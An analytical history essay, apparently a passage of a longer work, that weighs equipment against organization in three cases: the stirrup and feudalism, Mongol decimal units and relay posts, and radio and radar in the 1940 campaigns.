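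Alan Williams, David Edge and Tobias Capwell measured lance strikes by riders with and without stirrups for a 2016 article in the *Journal of the Arms and Armour Society*. They found that stirrups added less than 30 percent to the force of the blow, and called the gain insignificant. Fifteenth-century war saddles and lance rests doubled the energy that reached the target. The gain from stirrups might well matter to the man being struck, so "insignificant" seems a little strong. But if it was enough to remake society in the eighth century, it is odd that a much larger gain in the fifteenth did not do the same.

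In the 1980s Peter Connolly, an expert on the Roman army, rebuilt a Roman cavalry saddle, which had no stirrups but held the rider in place with four stiff horns, one at each corner of the seat. Ann Hyland, a historian and experienced rider, tried it on her own horse. Hemming writes that they conclusively showed that a rider can thrust with a heavy lance without stirrups.

Later trials of the same design suggest that "conclusively" is too strong. *Alternative Reconstruction of a First Century AD Roman Cavalry Saddle* reports a survey of 40 re-enactors who ride in Connolly's saddle. They felt stable from a walk to a gallop, except that less experienced riders had trouble at the trot. But they did not trust the saddle enough to lean out and use a sword, lance or bow to best effect. In a second study, 15 riders tried four saddles on a mechanical horse, and the Roman one compared favorably with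 three modern designs. Several riders complained that its wooden side boards kept them from wrapping their legs around the horse. Since nobody knows whether Roman saddles had such boards, some of the instability may come from the reconstruction. Neither study had riders strike anything with a lance.

The riders' complaint fits Alvarez's account. He found stirrups most valuable for sideways support in the close fighting after a charge, when the rider no longer had his lance and people on the ground were trying to pull him off. He also thought they helped mounted archers, who can rise in them to separate their bodies from the horse's motion. So stirrups probably made a horseman better at many things, but using the couched lance, on which White's argument rests, was among those they improved least.

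### When did the Franks have stirrups?

The stirrup came from East Asia. Bayarsaikhan, Turbat and colleagues (2023), in *The origins of saddles and riding technology in East Asia*, describe a Chinese tomb figurine from about AD 302 with a stirrup on the left side only, where it may have been just a step for mounting. Pictures of paired stirrups date from about 322, and by the middle of that century people in north-eastern China and Korea were burying pairs with their dead. In northern Mongolia archaeologists found one small iron stirrup beside human bone that radiocarbon places between 243 and 405. (A diet with much freshwater fish can make bone look older than it is, so the true date may be later.)

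Iron stirrups then spread west across Inner Asia and reached Europe by about 600. *The transformation of horse riding in the steppes during the 1st millennium* (Csiky 2020) concludes that they spread gradually, after several changes in form. The *Strategikon*, a Byzantine military handbook of about 600, contains the only clear written reference to stirrups from that time, according to KPU Pressbooks, the publisher of Hemming's chapters. Scholars long credited the Avars, a steppe people who settled in Hungary, with bringing stirrups to the Byzantines. But *On the Roman-Byzantine adoption of the stirrup once more*, a paper on a seventh-century stirrup from Aphrodisias in what is now Turkey, argues that the early examples vary too much to have a single source.

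So Charles Martel could have known about stirrups, but that does not show that his men used them. On this question, two 1970 articles by Donald Bullough and Bernard Bachrach did the most damage to White's theory. Both reexamined the Frankish written and archaeological evidence. Bachrach addressed White's points one at a time and argued that Martel's armies had made little use of the stirrup. Hemming reports that neither White nor anyone else had answered the two articles by 1992.

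Pictures support the same conclusion. Hemming, in *The Pictorial Evidence*, finds no stirrup in any securely dated manuscript before the early ninth century. One of the first to show them, the *Apocalypse of Valenciennes*, depicts two of the Four Horsemen with stirrups and two without. The lack of earlier examples is weak evidence, because few pictures survive from the eighth century and the Franks were by then giving up the custom of burying equipment with the dead. A new find might push the date back, and Arkeonews reports a 2025 study that interprets a curved line below a rider on an engraved brick as a stirrup. But a few early stirrups would not be enough for White's argument, which requires an army that had reorganized around them in the 730s. At Tours in 732, Martel's most famous victory, the Franks fought on foot.

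The couched lance came later still. At Hastings in 1066, the Anglo-Saxons had stirrups but fought on foot. The Bayeux Tapestry shows some Norman horsemen in that battle couching their lances and others throwing them or stabbing downward. KPU Pressbooks' *The Technological Advantages of the Stirrup* notes that not all of these horsemen have stirrups. Some historians think the full technique developed only around the First Crusade. It may also have needed a second saddle strap, which seems to date from the twelfth century. On this evidence, White's new way of fighting arrived more than three centuries after the social change it was supposed to have caused.

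The theory has nevertheless survived in teaching. Hemming quotes a 2021 edition of Bennett and Bardsley's *Medieval Europe*, a respected undergraduate textbook, which still attributes the rise of professional knights and their bonds with lords to the stirrup.

Some archaeologists make a similar claim about Asia. *Earliest 'true' saddle in east Asia discovered* (2023), a news report on the Mongolian finds, quotes the researchers' suggestion that "technological supremacy" in saddles and stirrups aided the rise of the Rouran, who built an empire on the Mongolian steppe around the fifth century. The dates show that people in Mongolia were early users, but not that they had a lead, because the Rouran's neighbors to the south and east had stirrups at about the same time. To support this claim, the researchers would need evidence that the peoples the Rouran defeated lacked stirrups.

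### Lancers without stirrups, and stirrups without knights

William Taylor, one of the researchers on the Mongolian study, told the University of Colorado Boulder that rigid saddles with stirrups gave rise to heavy cavalry. But in the study itself, Bayarsaikhan and colleagues write that better saddles helped heavy cavalry replace chariots across Eurasia by the end of the first millennium BC, about three centuries before the first known stirrup.

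Cataphracts, riders in armor on armored horses, appeared in the third century BC. White dismissed them as essentially armored bowmen, but many carried a long lance. Karwansaray Publishers, which specializes in ancient warfare, points to Persian tomb pictures of the third and fourth centuries AD that seem to show riders charging with lances and no stirrups. Sloan mentions a passage in the *Aethiopica*, a late Roman novel, in which straps around the horse carry the lance and the rider only steers it. If that is accurate, these riders had solved White's problem in another way, and how firmly they sat hardly mattered.

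Lancers could fight without stirrups, and having stirrups did not make a society feudal. Sloan observes that White never explained why other peoples had armored cavalry with stirrups but did not become feudal. The Byzantines used stirrups in a professional army. In the caliphate, the Muslim empire that fought the Franks at Tours, some Arab riders despised early leather stirrups as a sign of weakness, but a governor in Khurasan, in north-eastern Iran, made his troops adopt iron ones at the end of the seventh century. The caliphate paid its soldiers out of taxes, so it did not need to grant estates to raise cavalry. The Franks had much less tax money and a good deal of land.

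Peter Sawyer had already made the general point in 1963, in *Technical Determinism*, an article written with Rodney Hilton. "The stirrup made new methods possible, not inevitable," Sawyer wrote, so it could not by itself explain the changes that followed. White was known as a determinist for decades, although he had written in his own book that a new device "merely opens a door, it does not compel one to enter". MIT OpenCourseWare's *Student Book Review* (2016) reports that Alex Roland, discussed in the previous section, reread the book in 2003 and concluded that White's critics had largely missed these qualifications.

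Roland has a point, but it does not rescue the theory. White also wrote that few inventions have had "so catalytic an influence on history". That could be read modestly, since a catalyst speeds up a reaction between substances that are already present. But White's chapter gives no other reason why the Franks differed from everyone else with stirrups. If the stirrup only opened a door, it cannot explain why one people went through it and others did not, and the Franks do not seem to have had stirrups at the right time anyway.

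### Does strong infantry need a strong government?

A decline in infantry, rather than the stirrup, may explain why Europe's warriors took to horseback. The military historian Stephen Morillo suggests that cavalry did not get much better in the early Middle Ages, but infantry got worse because governments became too weak to train it.

Foot soldiers can stop a cavalry charge if they hold their ranks, as even Brunner admitted. But each man has to trust his neighbors to stand too, and he learns to do so only by drilling with them for a long time. Only a fairly effective government can assemble hundreds or thousands of men, feed them, pay them and keep them together long enough for that. Good horsemen, however, can come from rural landowners who already have horses, raise their sons to fight and train in small groups of friends and relatives. Morillo finds warrior elites of this kind in medieval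 Japan and China as well as in Europe, and argues that they dominate war where central government is weak.

Hans Delbrück, a German historian, made a similar argument around 1900, when he claimed that Frankish warriors were too individualistic for the discipline of a Roman legion. Morillo's version is better because it relies on the strength of a government, which is easier to observe than the temperament of a people.

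China is a poor test case because stirrups appeared there after the Han dynasty fell in 220 and the country broke apart, so we cannot separate the effects of the new equipment from those of weak government. Japan is more useful. Riders there used paired stirrups by the fifth century. Around 700 the imperial court set up a conscript army, most of it infantry, under a newly centralized state. In 792 it ended conscription in most provinces and turned to mounted men from leading local families, and such families became the warrior class over the following centuries. Riders had stirrups throughout, while the state's ability to raise foot soldiers rose and fell. That is roughly what Morillo would predict, although mounted archers had mattered in Japan all along.

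The Byzantine Empire is harder for Morillo's argument to explain. It had taxes, officials and a professional army, yet Sloan notes that cavalry supplanted infantry there too in the centuries after 378. One possible answer is that the Byzantines kept usable infantry and fought with both arms together, against enemies who were often mounted. But then strong government would make good infantry possible without making it the main arm, and Morillo's argument seems to depend on a stronger claim. The steppe empires are another exception. Their rulers could command obedience on a huge scale, but their armies still fought on horseback because nearly all their men could ride.

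The battle of Courtrai in 1302 poses a different problem for Morillo's theory that strong governments produce good infantry. Flemish town militias on foot destroyed an army of French knights there, and the militias belonged to cities, not to a powerful king. Morillo could say that a well-run city is a strong government on a small scale. That seems right, but the theory would become hard to refute if we looked for a strong government only after finding good infantry. A fair test would first measure a government's strength in other ways, such as how much tax it collected or whether it paid soldiers all year, and then check whether good infantry followed.

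Even so, Morillo's account fits the available evidence better than White's. It explains why cavalry could rise in places where the stirrup was old, new or absent. The Byzantine case limits his account but doesn't contradict what it says about infantry.

### Technological does not mean decisive

The stirrup's effect on an army depended on the saddle, on years of riding practice, and on whether the ruler paid his horsemen in coin or in land. We still count the stirrup as a technology, so dependence on institutions should not disqualify a way of grouping soldiers, even if it works only where people are disciplined and someone can enforce it.

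Equipment can fail to decide an outcome in two ways, and the stirrup controversy involves both. The device may do less than people think, as the lance tests suggest about stirrups in a charge. Or it may do a great deal, but only in combination with other things, as Krepinevich describes for guns and tactics. Only the second kind of case would show how equipment and institutions work together. The stirrup is weak evidence for that, because its own contribution to the charge was probably modest.

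The stirrup counts as a technological advantage whether or not it was decisive, because "technological" describes the kind of advantage and not its effect. A historian who shows that one side had better equipment still has to show that the equipment won the war. Stirrups cannot have made the difference for the Mongols, because their mounted opponents also had them by the thirteenth century.

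## Are decimal units and relay posts technologies?

The stirrup is clearly a technology, but it may have had little effect on the outcome of conquests. Many historians think the Mongol army's decimal units mattered a great deal, but these consisted almost entirely of rules, so it is less obvious that they were a technology. The Mongol relay post, or yam, is an intermediate case because it combined buildings, horses and official passes with rules and duties.

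### Commanding ten thousand men

May's *Mongol Warfare in the Pre-Dissolution Period* gives the Mongol names of the decimal units as arban (ten), jaghun (a hundred), mingghan (a thousand) and tümen (ten thousand).

Decimal units solve the problem that one person cannot give orders to thousands of people and check that they obey. The general of a tümen, a force of 10,000, deals with ten leaders of a thousand. Each of them deals with ten leaders of a hundred, each of whom deals with ten leaders of ten. A leader of ten has nine or ten riders under him, depending on whether he counts as a member of his own squad. Nobody has more than ten direct subordinates, and an order reaches every rider in four steps. The arrangement needs 1,111 posts of command, including the general's. One more level would let a commander direct 100,000 men while still dealing with only ten.

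With standard units, a commander also knew roughly how many men he had. May writes that steppe armies were mostly gatherings of tribes until the time of the Khitans, a people who ruled northern China and Mongolia from 907 to 1125. Each chief led however many followers he had. According to World History Encyclopedia, Chinggis Khan's reorganized state began with 98 units of a thousand, and each had to supply 1,000 men.

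A chain of command works only if the people in it obey. John of Plano Carpini, a Franciscan friar whom the pope sent to the Mongols in the 1240s, reported that the Mongols put a whole squad of ten to death if a few of its men fled in battle. If a whole squad fled and the rest of its hundred did not, they put the whole hundred to death. Squad members also had to rescue any of their men the enemy captured. These rules gave each man a strong reason to watch the other nine, so much of the supervision took place inside the squad.

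### How the relay post worked

A rider who changes to a rested horse every few dozen kilometers can keep up a speed that no single horse could. Mongol couriers found fresh horses waiting at the stations. Mongol soldiers changed horses too, but they brought their spares with them, and the spares tired even without a rider.

*The Postal Relay System in Western Asia under the Mongol Rule* (Kim 2022) takes its best distance figures from Rashid al-Din, a Persian historian and minister under the Mongols. He counted 37 stations between Karakorum, the Mongol capital, and northern China, spaced about 30 kilometers apart for a total of roughly 1,100 kilometers. A different unit of a thousand protected each station. A Chinese source divides the stations in the north into 57 for wagons, 38 for horses and 24 for secret messages. Qalam's *Passports, Inns, and Express Delivery in the Thirteenth Century*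 cites the historian Marie Favereau's account of these services, in which oxen, camels and strong horses pulled the carts, single riders carried the regular post, and riders with the most important messages traveled without stopping.

The relay's speed is harder to establish. WordDisk's *Postal service system originating from the Mongol-period*, an encyclopedia article flagged for missing citations, gives 200 to 300 kilometers a day. Meir, in *The Architects of the Steppe*, an essay on a University of New Mexico site, gives 60 to 70 miles, or about 100 to 110 kilometers. The relay would hardly have been worth running at that speed, since World History Encyclopedia gives 95 to 120 kilometers a day for ordinary Mongol cavalry.

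Carpini's journey suggests that a young courier with urgent news could plausibly cover 200 kilometers a day. Vér (2016), in *The postal system of the Mongol Empire in northeastern Turkestan*, writes that Carpini had to ride with five or six relays of horses a day. If the stations on his route were also 30 kilometers apart and he changed horses at each one, he covered 150 to 180 kilometers a day, at about sixty years of age. At 200 kilometers a day, a courier would have crossed from Karakorum to northern China in under six days, while a rider at the cavalry's best pace would have needed at least nine.

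Other people had to provide the envoys' horses and food. Juvaini, another Persian historian, wrote that the Mongols assigned each station a fixed number of men and animals, with food and drink, and made two tümens responsible for supplying it. (A tümen here was a census district, not an army unit.) Envoys carried a tablet, the paiza, or a written decree to show that they could use the stations. One Mongol ruler of Iran issued an edict for the pope's envoys that ordered his officials to give them horses, drinks, bread, and broth.

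In western Asia a new tax paid for the stations, labor levies and the travel of envoys. It raised 70 dinars a year from every ten people, with each person paying between one and ten dinars according to wealth. In 1258, while the Mongols were conquering the region, their governor raised the top rate to 500.

### Things, rules and obligations

Decimal units and relay posts both include physical things, stated rules, and obligations that people actually meet. The rules and the obligations are distinct because a ruler can issue a rule that nobody follows.

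| | Decimal army | Relay post |
|---|---|---|
| Physical things | Hardly any, apart from the drums and gongs that conveyed orders | Stations, horses, carts, food stores, tablets |
| Codified rules | Sizes of units, chain of command, penalties for flight | Distance between stations, who may use them, what an envoy receives, which service carries which message |
| Social obligations | Military service for men aged 14 to 60, obedience to the appointed leader, rescue of captured comrades | Guard duty by units of a thousand, supplies from the tümens, taxes, the work of the station keepers |

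The decimal army is almost pure organization, so it is a technology only under the broad definition.

The relay post combined equipment, such as stations, carts and tablets, with organization. Its horses are harder to classify, because people breed them rather than make them, though Diamond includes them in military technology. Writers who call the yam a technology usually mean the whole system. Clemson University's *Medieval*, an open textbook, lists it among technological developments, and Meir compares it to email. But any settled state could build a hut and keep horses there, so the equipment was less remarkable than the organization needed to keep thousands of huts stocked.

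The obligations can fail while the equipment and the rules remain, as happened in Iran. According to Rashid al-Din, the system was in disorder before Ghazan, who ruled from 1295 to 1304, reformed it. Royal wives, princes, falconers, leopard hunters and grooms all sent out envoys, some of them over private lawsuits. Envoys took far more than the law allowed, and they competed for horses so fiercely that even those on minor business traveled with two or three hundred armed men. Thieves stole the tablets and posed as envoys. Governors collected extra taxes for the post and kept most of the money.

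Rashid al-Din had advised Ghazan on the reforms, so he had a reason to make the earlier situation look bad. His remark that 5,000 horses at each station would not have been enough is surely an exaggeration. Still, the failure he describes is believable. Iran had stations, tablets and laws about their use, but nobody made powerful people obey the laws.

Under the broad definition, a side has a working social technology only while people follow its rules, so two armies with identical rules can differ in technology if only one of them follows the rules. Enforcement is then a kind of maintenance. One could object that a rule is a technology but people's obedience to it is not, because a foreigner can take home only the rule. But we don't treat equipment this way. An army whose bows have all rotted has no lead in archery, even if its craftsmen remember how to make them.

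### Did the losers have them too?

One test is whether the losing side had the same device. If it did, the device may have been necessary for the victory, as tanks may have been for Germany in 1940, but it does not explain why the winning side won.

The Xiongnu, steppe people who fought China's Han dynasty, had decimal ranks some 1,400 years before Chinggis Khan. The Chinese historian Sima Qian described these ranks around 100 BC in his chapter on the Xiongnu, *匈奴列傳* (available at the Chinese Text Project). Below the ruler were 24 chiefs, who each appointed their own leaders of a thousand, a hundred and ten. All 24 had the title "ten thousand horsemen", but the smaller commands had only several thousand.

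The Xiongnu show that decimal units were an old idea, but they disappeared long before the Mongols. The Jurchen are a better case because their Jin dynasty ruled northern China until the Mongols destroyed it in 1234. The Jurchen enrolled their own people in units called meng'an and mouke, nominally a thousand and a hundred strong, although the real numbers varied. May writes that Chinggis Khan drew on both Khitan and Jurchen formations when he built his army. So decimal units did not distinguish the Mongols from the Jin. This result holds only for the Jin and any other enemy with similar units, because the test has to compare the Mongols with one opponent at a time.

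Relay posts were just as old. In the fifth century BC the Greek historian Herodotus described Persian couriers who passed messages along a line of waiting men and horses. The Roman state post had stations and official passes, and communities along the roads had to supply animals. The Tang dynasty, which ruled China from 618 to 907, kept more than a thousand stations.

Unlike those states, the Song fought the Mongols, and they also had a fast post. Shen Kuo, an eleventh-century Song official, wrote that it had three grades, as the Mongol post later did, and that its fastest couriers covered more than 500 li (over 250 kilometers) a day. If his figure and the usual one for the Mongols are both about right, Song couriers were about as fast as Mongol couriers.

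The Mongol post covered a much larger area than the Song one, mostly because of the conquests themselves. Vér concludes that some kind of relay already worked in Chinggis Khan's lifetime, and that his son Ögödei reformed it in 1234 and joined its parts together. Vér also cites the historian Adam Silverstein's view that the yam was a response to the empire's rapid expansion. The first stations in western Asia date from around 1240. So the full system cannot explain the early victories, although it probably helped with later ones. When Khubilai's brother Hülegü set out to conquer western Asia in the 1250s, he sent express messengers ahead to tell local leaders to prepare troops and weapons.

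### What the Mongols did differently

The Mongols and the Xiongnu had similar ranks but chose men for them differently. Sima Qian writes that the great Xiongnu offices were hereditary and that three clans ranked as noble. In Qalam's interview *War and Peace in the Mongol Empire*, May says that Chinggis Khan dismantled the old system of elite lineages and gave many of the new units to commoners who had proved their ability. The Macmillan textbook adds that he broke up conquered tribes in particular and scattered their members among the units. A Xiongnu leader of a thousand owed his position to one of the 24 chiefs, who might have plans of his own, while his Mongol counterpart was much more likely to owe it to the khan.

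Xiongnu and Mongol rules about plunder also differed. Each Xiongnu warrior kept the goods and captives he took, so according to Sima Qian the men flocked to profit and scattered when things went badly. In 1202, before a battle with the Tatars, Chinggis Khan told his men to leave the plunder until they had won, and to regroup at a set place if the enemy drove them back. May calls this a radical departure from the traditional way of fighting. According to World History Encyclopedia, the Mongols later had a special body to make sure that booty was shared correctly.

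Harsh enforcement, however, was not new. Chinggis Khan once told his general Sübedei to kill on the spot any soldier who disobeyed his orders about horses, except for men the khan knew personally, whom Sübedei was to send back to him. But long before him, Modu, who made the Xiongnu a great power, had trained his riders just as severely. He ordered them to shoot at whatever he shot at with a whistling arrow, and when he aimed at his own horse and then at his wife, he executed those who hesitated. When he aimed at his father, the ruler, everyone shot. The story may be partly legend, but it suggests that steppe armies enforced discipline by execution as early as they used units of ten.

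May thinks that discipline separated the Mongols from their contemporaries, and that bringing it to the tribes of Mongolia may have been Chinggis Khan's greatest achievement. He argues partly that other nomads were just as mobile and also relied on the bow, yet lost. This is good evidence that equipment doesn't explain the Mongols' success, but weaker evidence that discipline does, because their rivals also lacked Chinggis Khan and may have had worse luck. The direct evidence for discipline is mostly anecdotes from Mongol tradition and from foreigners, and we can't tell from them how much stricter the Mongols were than the people they defeated.

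May allows for one possible advantage in equipment, since bows from Mongolia seem to have differed in power from those of other steppe peoples. But that would have helped Chinggis Khan only abroad, not against his first opponents in Mongolia.

Another proposed explanation is loyalty. Isegoria's *Discipline and Flexibility* (2014), a blog post, quotes the writer T. Greer, who argues that Chinggis Khan had the complete loyalty of his troops and generals, which the kingdoms he destroyed and every other nomadic confederation lacked, and that he could therefore send independent armies in several directions at once. May also considers loyalty a possible factor, since Chinggis Khan promoted men from every level of society and they had reason to be grateful.

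Most of these differences can count as technology under the broad definition, because another ruler could forbid early plunder, appoint commoners or mix tribes in the same unit, even if he found it hard to make the change last. Loyalty to a particular leader, however, is not a technology under either definition. It is a result that such methods may produce, with the help of the leader's character and success. Copying all of Chinggis Khan's promotion rules would not by itself have given a rival men who wanted to follow him across Asia.

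### Causes that are neither equipment nor organization

Specialists also name causes that have little to do with equipment or organization. May emphasizes that Mongolian horses could live on pasture, had unmatched endurance, and were in almost unlimited supply. The Mongols owed this mainly to their grasslands and way of life. Divisions among their enemies also helped, though the Mongols encouraged these by stirring up rebellions and courting oppressed groups. In the Qalam interview, May says that people often credit Chinggis Khan with organizing an effective army but mention his tactical and strategic genius far less. He also thinks that the shah of Khwarazm, whose empire lay in Central Asia and Persia, went to war because he believed the Mongols could not keep up a long war against fortified cities. The war thus came partly from the shah's misjudgment, which is not a Mongol technology under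 any definition.

Terror is harder to classify. May describes a calculated policy in which cities that surrendered paid tribute and survived, while those that resisted faced massacre. The Mongols let some survivors escape to spread the news to other cities. This was a repeatable method of achieving a purpose, so it meets the broad definition, although few people would call a massacre a technology. Anyone who uses that definition has to accept this result or add a condition, such as counting a way of dealing with people only if it coordinates those who use it. That condition would exclude threats against an enemy but still include the unit of ten.

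Good leadership can be taught. May points out that most medieval states produced a few good commanders and then none for generations, while the Mongols had good ones for decades. He attributes this to systematic training. According to World History Encyclopedia, the khan's bodyguard of 10,000 men trained commanders for the other units. A way of training generals is a repeatable method, so under the broad definition some of what the textbook calls better leadership was also a technology.

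## Why did radio and radar help some forces more than others in 1940?

Historians have equipment inventories for 1940, which they lack for thirteenth-century battles. They know roughly how many tanks France and Germany sent into battle that May, and what British and German radar sets could detect that summer. In both campaigns the two sides had similar enough equipment that many historians explain the result by how each side used it. Krepinevich, for example, claims that France had its own tanks, aircraft and radios and still lost in six weeks.

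### French and German tanks

The tank counts support him, since neither shows France with fewer tanks than Germany. Doughty (1974), in *De Gaulle's Concept of a Mobile, Professional Army*, counted about 2,400 tanks available for combat on each side. *The Chieftain's Hatch*, a column on the website of the video game World of Tanks, lists more than 3,200 French tanks and about 2,400 German ones.

French tanks were also at least as good as German ones. The S35 cavalry tank had a 47 mm gun, while the Panzer III, designed to fight other tanks, had a 37 mm gun. More than half of the German force consisted of light tanks with a 20 mm gun or only machine guns. Lloyd Clark also thinks the French had the better tanks, according to a New York Journal of Books review of his history of the campaign, *Blitzkrieg*.

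According to The National Interest's *France Had a Tank That Could Have Crushed Hitler's Best*, four out of five French S35 tanks had no radio. That is a journalist's figure and covers only one model, but the French high command seems to have been no better supplied. HistoryNet reports that Maurice Gamelin, the commander in chief of all French forces, had no radio in his headquarters on the edge of Paris. The Germans put small two-way sets in tanks, trucks, command vehicles and even motorcycles with sidecars.

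So Krepinevich is right that both countries had radios, but wrong that the two armies had equal use of them. Under the narrow definition, Germany led technologically in one kind of equipment and France in another. France could have closed the gap in radios by spending more. Small Wars Journal's *A Policy of Defeat* puts the French army's spending on communications equipment at 0.15 percent of its budget between 1923 and 1939.

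### What each army wanted radios for

The French army bought few radios because its doctrine hardly called for them. French officers planned for what they called the methodical battle. Units would advance on a strict timetable between lines drawn on the map, called phase lines, and no unit could go past one until all had reached it. Defensive fire would weaken an attacker, and then a massed counterattack would destroy him. In such a battle, commanders could write most orders before the fighting started and send most of the rest by telephone or messenger.

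A German panzer division combined tanks with other mechanized troops, and its commanders had to direct it while it moved. If the lead company found an undefended bridge, its commander could report it by radio, neighboring companies could turn toward it, and the division could send fuel and infantry after them within the hour. Without radios, someone would have had to drive back with the news, and the defenders might have blown up the bridge before he returned.

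The S35 suited the methodical battle better than mobile warfare. Its commander also had to work the gun, and his turret had no hatch from which he could look around, so even with a radio he would have had little attention to spare for other tanks. Adding radios to the French army in 1939 would therefore have changed less than the German example suggests. The French army did without some equipment because of its doctrine, the reverse of Van Creveld's view, quoted earlier, that military technology largely dictates how armies organize.

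The doctrine had political roots. Doughty explains that French republicans believed in the "nation in arms", a mass of citizen-soldiers who would rise to defend the country but never start a war. They associated large tank formations with attack, and with professional soldiers who might turn against the Republic. When Charles de Gaulle, then a lieutenant colonel, proposed an armored force in 1934, he insisted that its 100,000 men be professionals. Public debate then centered on professional armies, and France rejected the plan without properly considering what massed tanks could do.

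As a result, Doughty writes, the French scattered three armored divisions, three mechanized divisions and 27 separate tank battalions among eight armies. The Germans put their ten armored divisions into one armored group, two separate corps and one separate division. Clark thinks if the French had concentrated their tanks as the Germans did, they could have seriously disrupted the German advance on several occasions, or even stopped it.

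### Other explanations of the fall of France

The German plan might explain the victory even if radio contributed little. HistoryNet's review of *The Blitzkrieg Legend* describes how an attack in the north drew the Allies forward to the Dyle River in Belgium and to Breda in the Netherlands, while the main panzer force came through the Ardennes forest behind them and crossed the Meuse at Sedan. Gamelin had sent his main reserve, the French Seventh Army, toward Breda, so he had little left to close the gap at Sedan.

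Air power is another possible explanation. Quarterly Review's *Victory in the West 1940 Accident or Design* quotes the German military historian Karl-Heinz Frieser, who defines Blitzkrieg as the concentrated use of armor and air power to confuse the enemy by surprise and speed, break through and encircle him. The definition doesn't mention radio, though it is hard to see how an army could coordinate such an attack without it.

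Frieser's *The Blitzkrieg Legend*, which first appeared in 1995 as the official German history of the campaign, leaves a good deal of room for chance. According to the publisher's summary, both sides had solid military systems and sound plans, and the German victory was not inevitable. Frieser thinks the outcome depended on how well each side carried out its plans, including improvised ones, amid the confusion of battle. An army that improvises better than its enemy will usually have better communications and commanders with more freedom to act, so his view is compatible with a large role for radio doctrine. It is equally compatible with a large role for a few bold generals who took risks that happened to succeed.

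On these accounts, radio was probably a supporting cause. It let the panzers go further before the French could respond, but the Ardennes plan had put them where the French were weak. An operational plan is a single decision rather than a repeatable method, so it is not a technology even under the broad definition. If the plan was the main cause of the German victory, then technology in either sense explains less of that victory than Krepinevich supposed.

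### From radar echo to fighter

From July 1940, Britain had to stop German bombers. Radar detects aircraft by sending out radio pulses and timing the echoes, and it gave Britain much earlier warning than watching and listening. Fighter pilots still had to find the bombers in a large sky. The organization that directed them to the bombers is called the Dowding system, after Hugh Dowding, the head of the Royal Air Force's Fighter Command.

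The information came from radar and from observers on the ground. By that summer the Chain Home network had 30 radar stations, and another 31, called Chain Home Low, detected low-flying aircraft. Once a raid had crossed the coast, observers with binoculars tracked it. The political scientist Jon Lindsay counts 1,000 observation posts, according to Susan Landau's contribution to the roundtable that opens with Grossman's *Book Review*.

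The radar stations sent their reports to a filter room at Fighter Command, where the staff worked out the location, height, direction and size of each raid. Suppose two stations stood 30 kilometers apart on a straight coast, and one measured an aircraft at 50 kilometers and the other at 40. The aircraft would lie on a circle around each station, and the circles would cross over the sea at only one point, 40 kilometers straight out from the second station. But if two raids approached at once, each station would report two distances, and the circles could cross at four points, only two of which had aircraft. The staff had to decide which crossings were real, using other stations, earlier positions and a sense of which reports tended to be wrong.

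Invention & Technology's *Radar Saves The Day* describes how women then moved colored markers across a large map as the picture became clearer. Fighter Command passed the tracks to its regional groups and to the sector stations below them, whose controllers ordered squadrons into the air and steered them toward the bombers by radio. The fighters also emitted radio signals so that the controllers could tell them from the enemy. A report could travel from a radar station through headquarters to a sector in as little as four minutes. Every minute saved mattered because a bomber flying at 300 kilometers per hour covers 20 kilometers in four minutes.

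The Royal Air Force had to develop these procedures itself over several years, according to *Technological Innovation During Protracted War* (2015), a study by the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment that draws heavily on the historian Alan Beyerchen. In August 1936 Dowding and the chemist Henry Tizard, who led the government's scientific committee on air defense, began trials at the Biggin Hill airfield to see how close a ground controller could bring a fighter to a bomber. The trials should have lasted a few months, but they showed that the existing methods for sorting contradictory reports, plotting tracks and assigning targets were inadequate, so scientists and officers continued them side by side for two years.

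During the air exercises of 1939, scientists in the operations rooms noticed that controllers often lost track of a raid when it passed from one section to another. They recommended giving one officer the sole job of following raids between sections. This organizational innovation required no new equipment, and it made every radar set on the coast more useful.

*Information and the Air Defence Revolution, 1917–40* (2007) traces the origins of Britain's air defence system to the First World War, when the country had to defend itself against German airships and bombers. Britain therefore already had experience of collecting reports and directing fighters when radar gave it much better reports.

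The filter room is hard to classify as either equipment or organization. In Howard and Guilmartin's *Two Historians in Technology and War* (1994), the military historian John Guilmartin defines technology by its physical artifacts, but he includes the knowledge needed to operate them and to support their users. That clearly covers reading the screen of one radar set. Combining the reports of thirty sets is organization in the ordinary sense, because it coordinates many people who never touch the same machine. But a British officer in 1940 could reasonably have described this as just learning how to operate radar.

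### Better sets and slower warnings

Germany had better radar than Britain when the war began. The Office of Net Assessment credits German firms with the widest range of sets, the finest resolution and the sturdiest construction. Britain's Chain Home was already obsolete by comparison. The Freya, a German early-warning radar, could detect aircraft at about 100 kilometers, and the Würzburg also measured their height.

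The German air force treated radar mainly as a replacement for ground observers and connected it to their communications network, which was too slow and had too little capacity. Each air district defended its own targets, with no filter room and no central control. At night, controllers sent fighters to where they expected the British. When observers on the ground reported hearing engines, controllers sent up more fighters, and the Germans sometimes fired on one another in the dark. Germany did not put radar warning, guns and fighters under one headquarters until February 1944.

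Rivalry between the services made this worse. The German navy had sponsored the radar that became Freya and kept it secret from the air force until a demonstration in July 1938. When Hermann Göring, who commanded the air force, objected, the navy told him that his service could invent its own.

### Why central control helped in Britain and hurt in France

Lindsay's *Information Technology and Military Power* offers an explanation of both cases, although France is not one of his examples. Its chapter on the Battle of Britain, *Strategic and Organizational Conditions for Success*, attributes Britain's victory to "a well-managed solution to the well-constrained problem of air defense". Germany had the harder problem of bombing Britain into giving in, and handled it in a more insular way.

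In Lindsay's terms, a constrained problem has clear limits, while an unconstrained one is ambiguous and keeps changing. Fighter Command faced a constrained problem because it knew that the bombers would cross a narrow sea toward a fairly small set of targets. An army can respond to either kind of problem with an institutionalized solution, which runs on fixed rules and central control, or with an organic one, which the users improvise. Grossman and Landau describe the four combinations as follows.

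| | Fixed rules and central control | Users improvise |
|---|---|---|
| Clear, limited problem | "Managed practice", the best case | "Problematic practice", in which local fixes pull apart |
| Ambiguous, changing problem | "Insulated practice", in which the rules no longer match events | "Adaptive practice", which works but is hard to copy elsewhere |

The French army and Fighter Command both relied on central control. Central control worked for Fighter Command because it faced roughly the same problem each day. The French army had written its timetable for a slow battle, so its rules no longer fit when the panzers crossed the Meuse and the battle sped up. If this is right, nobody can rank armies as better or worse organized in general, because the same command system can help in one campaign and hurt in another. This is also true of weapons, since a pike works well against cavalry and poorly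 against cannon.

According to the Office of Net Assessment, Beyerchen holds that Germany did better with radio than with radar because its strategy was offensive, so it concentrated on the device that helped it attack. Britain expected to be on the defensive and saw radar as an answer to the speed that radio had given the attacker. Beyerchen's *From radio to radar* (1996) begins with the German inventor Christian Hülsmeyer, who demonstrated in 1904 that reflected radio waves could detect objects up to about five kilometers away. Shipping companies were impressed, but nobody bought the device. Money was short, ships could already communicate by wireless, and it took imagination to see its use. Beyerchen concludes that an invention succeeds when laymen can envision its possibilities.

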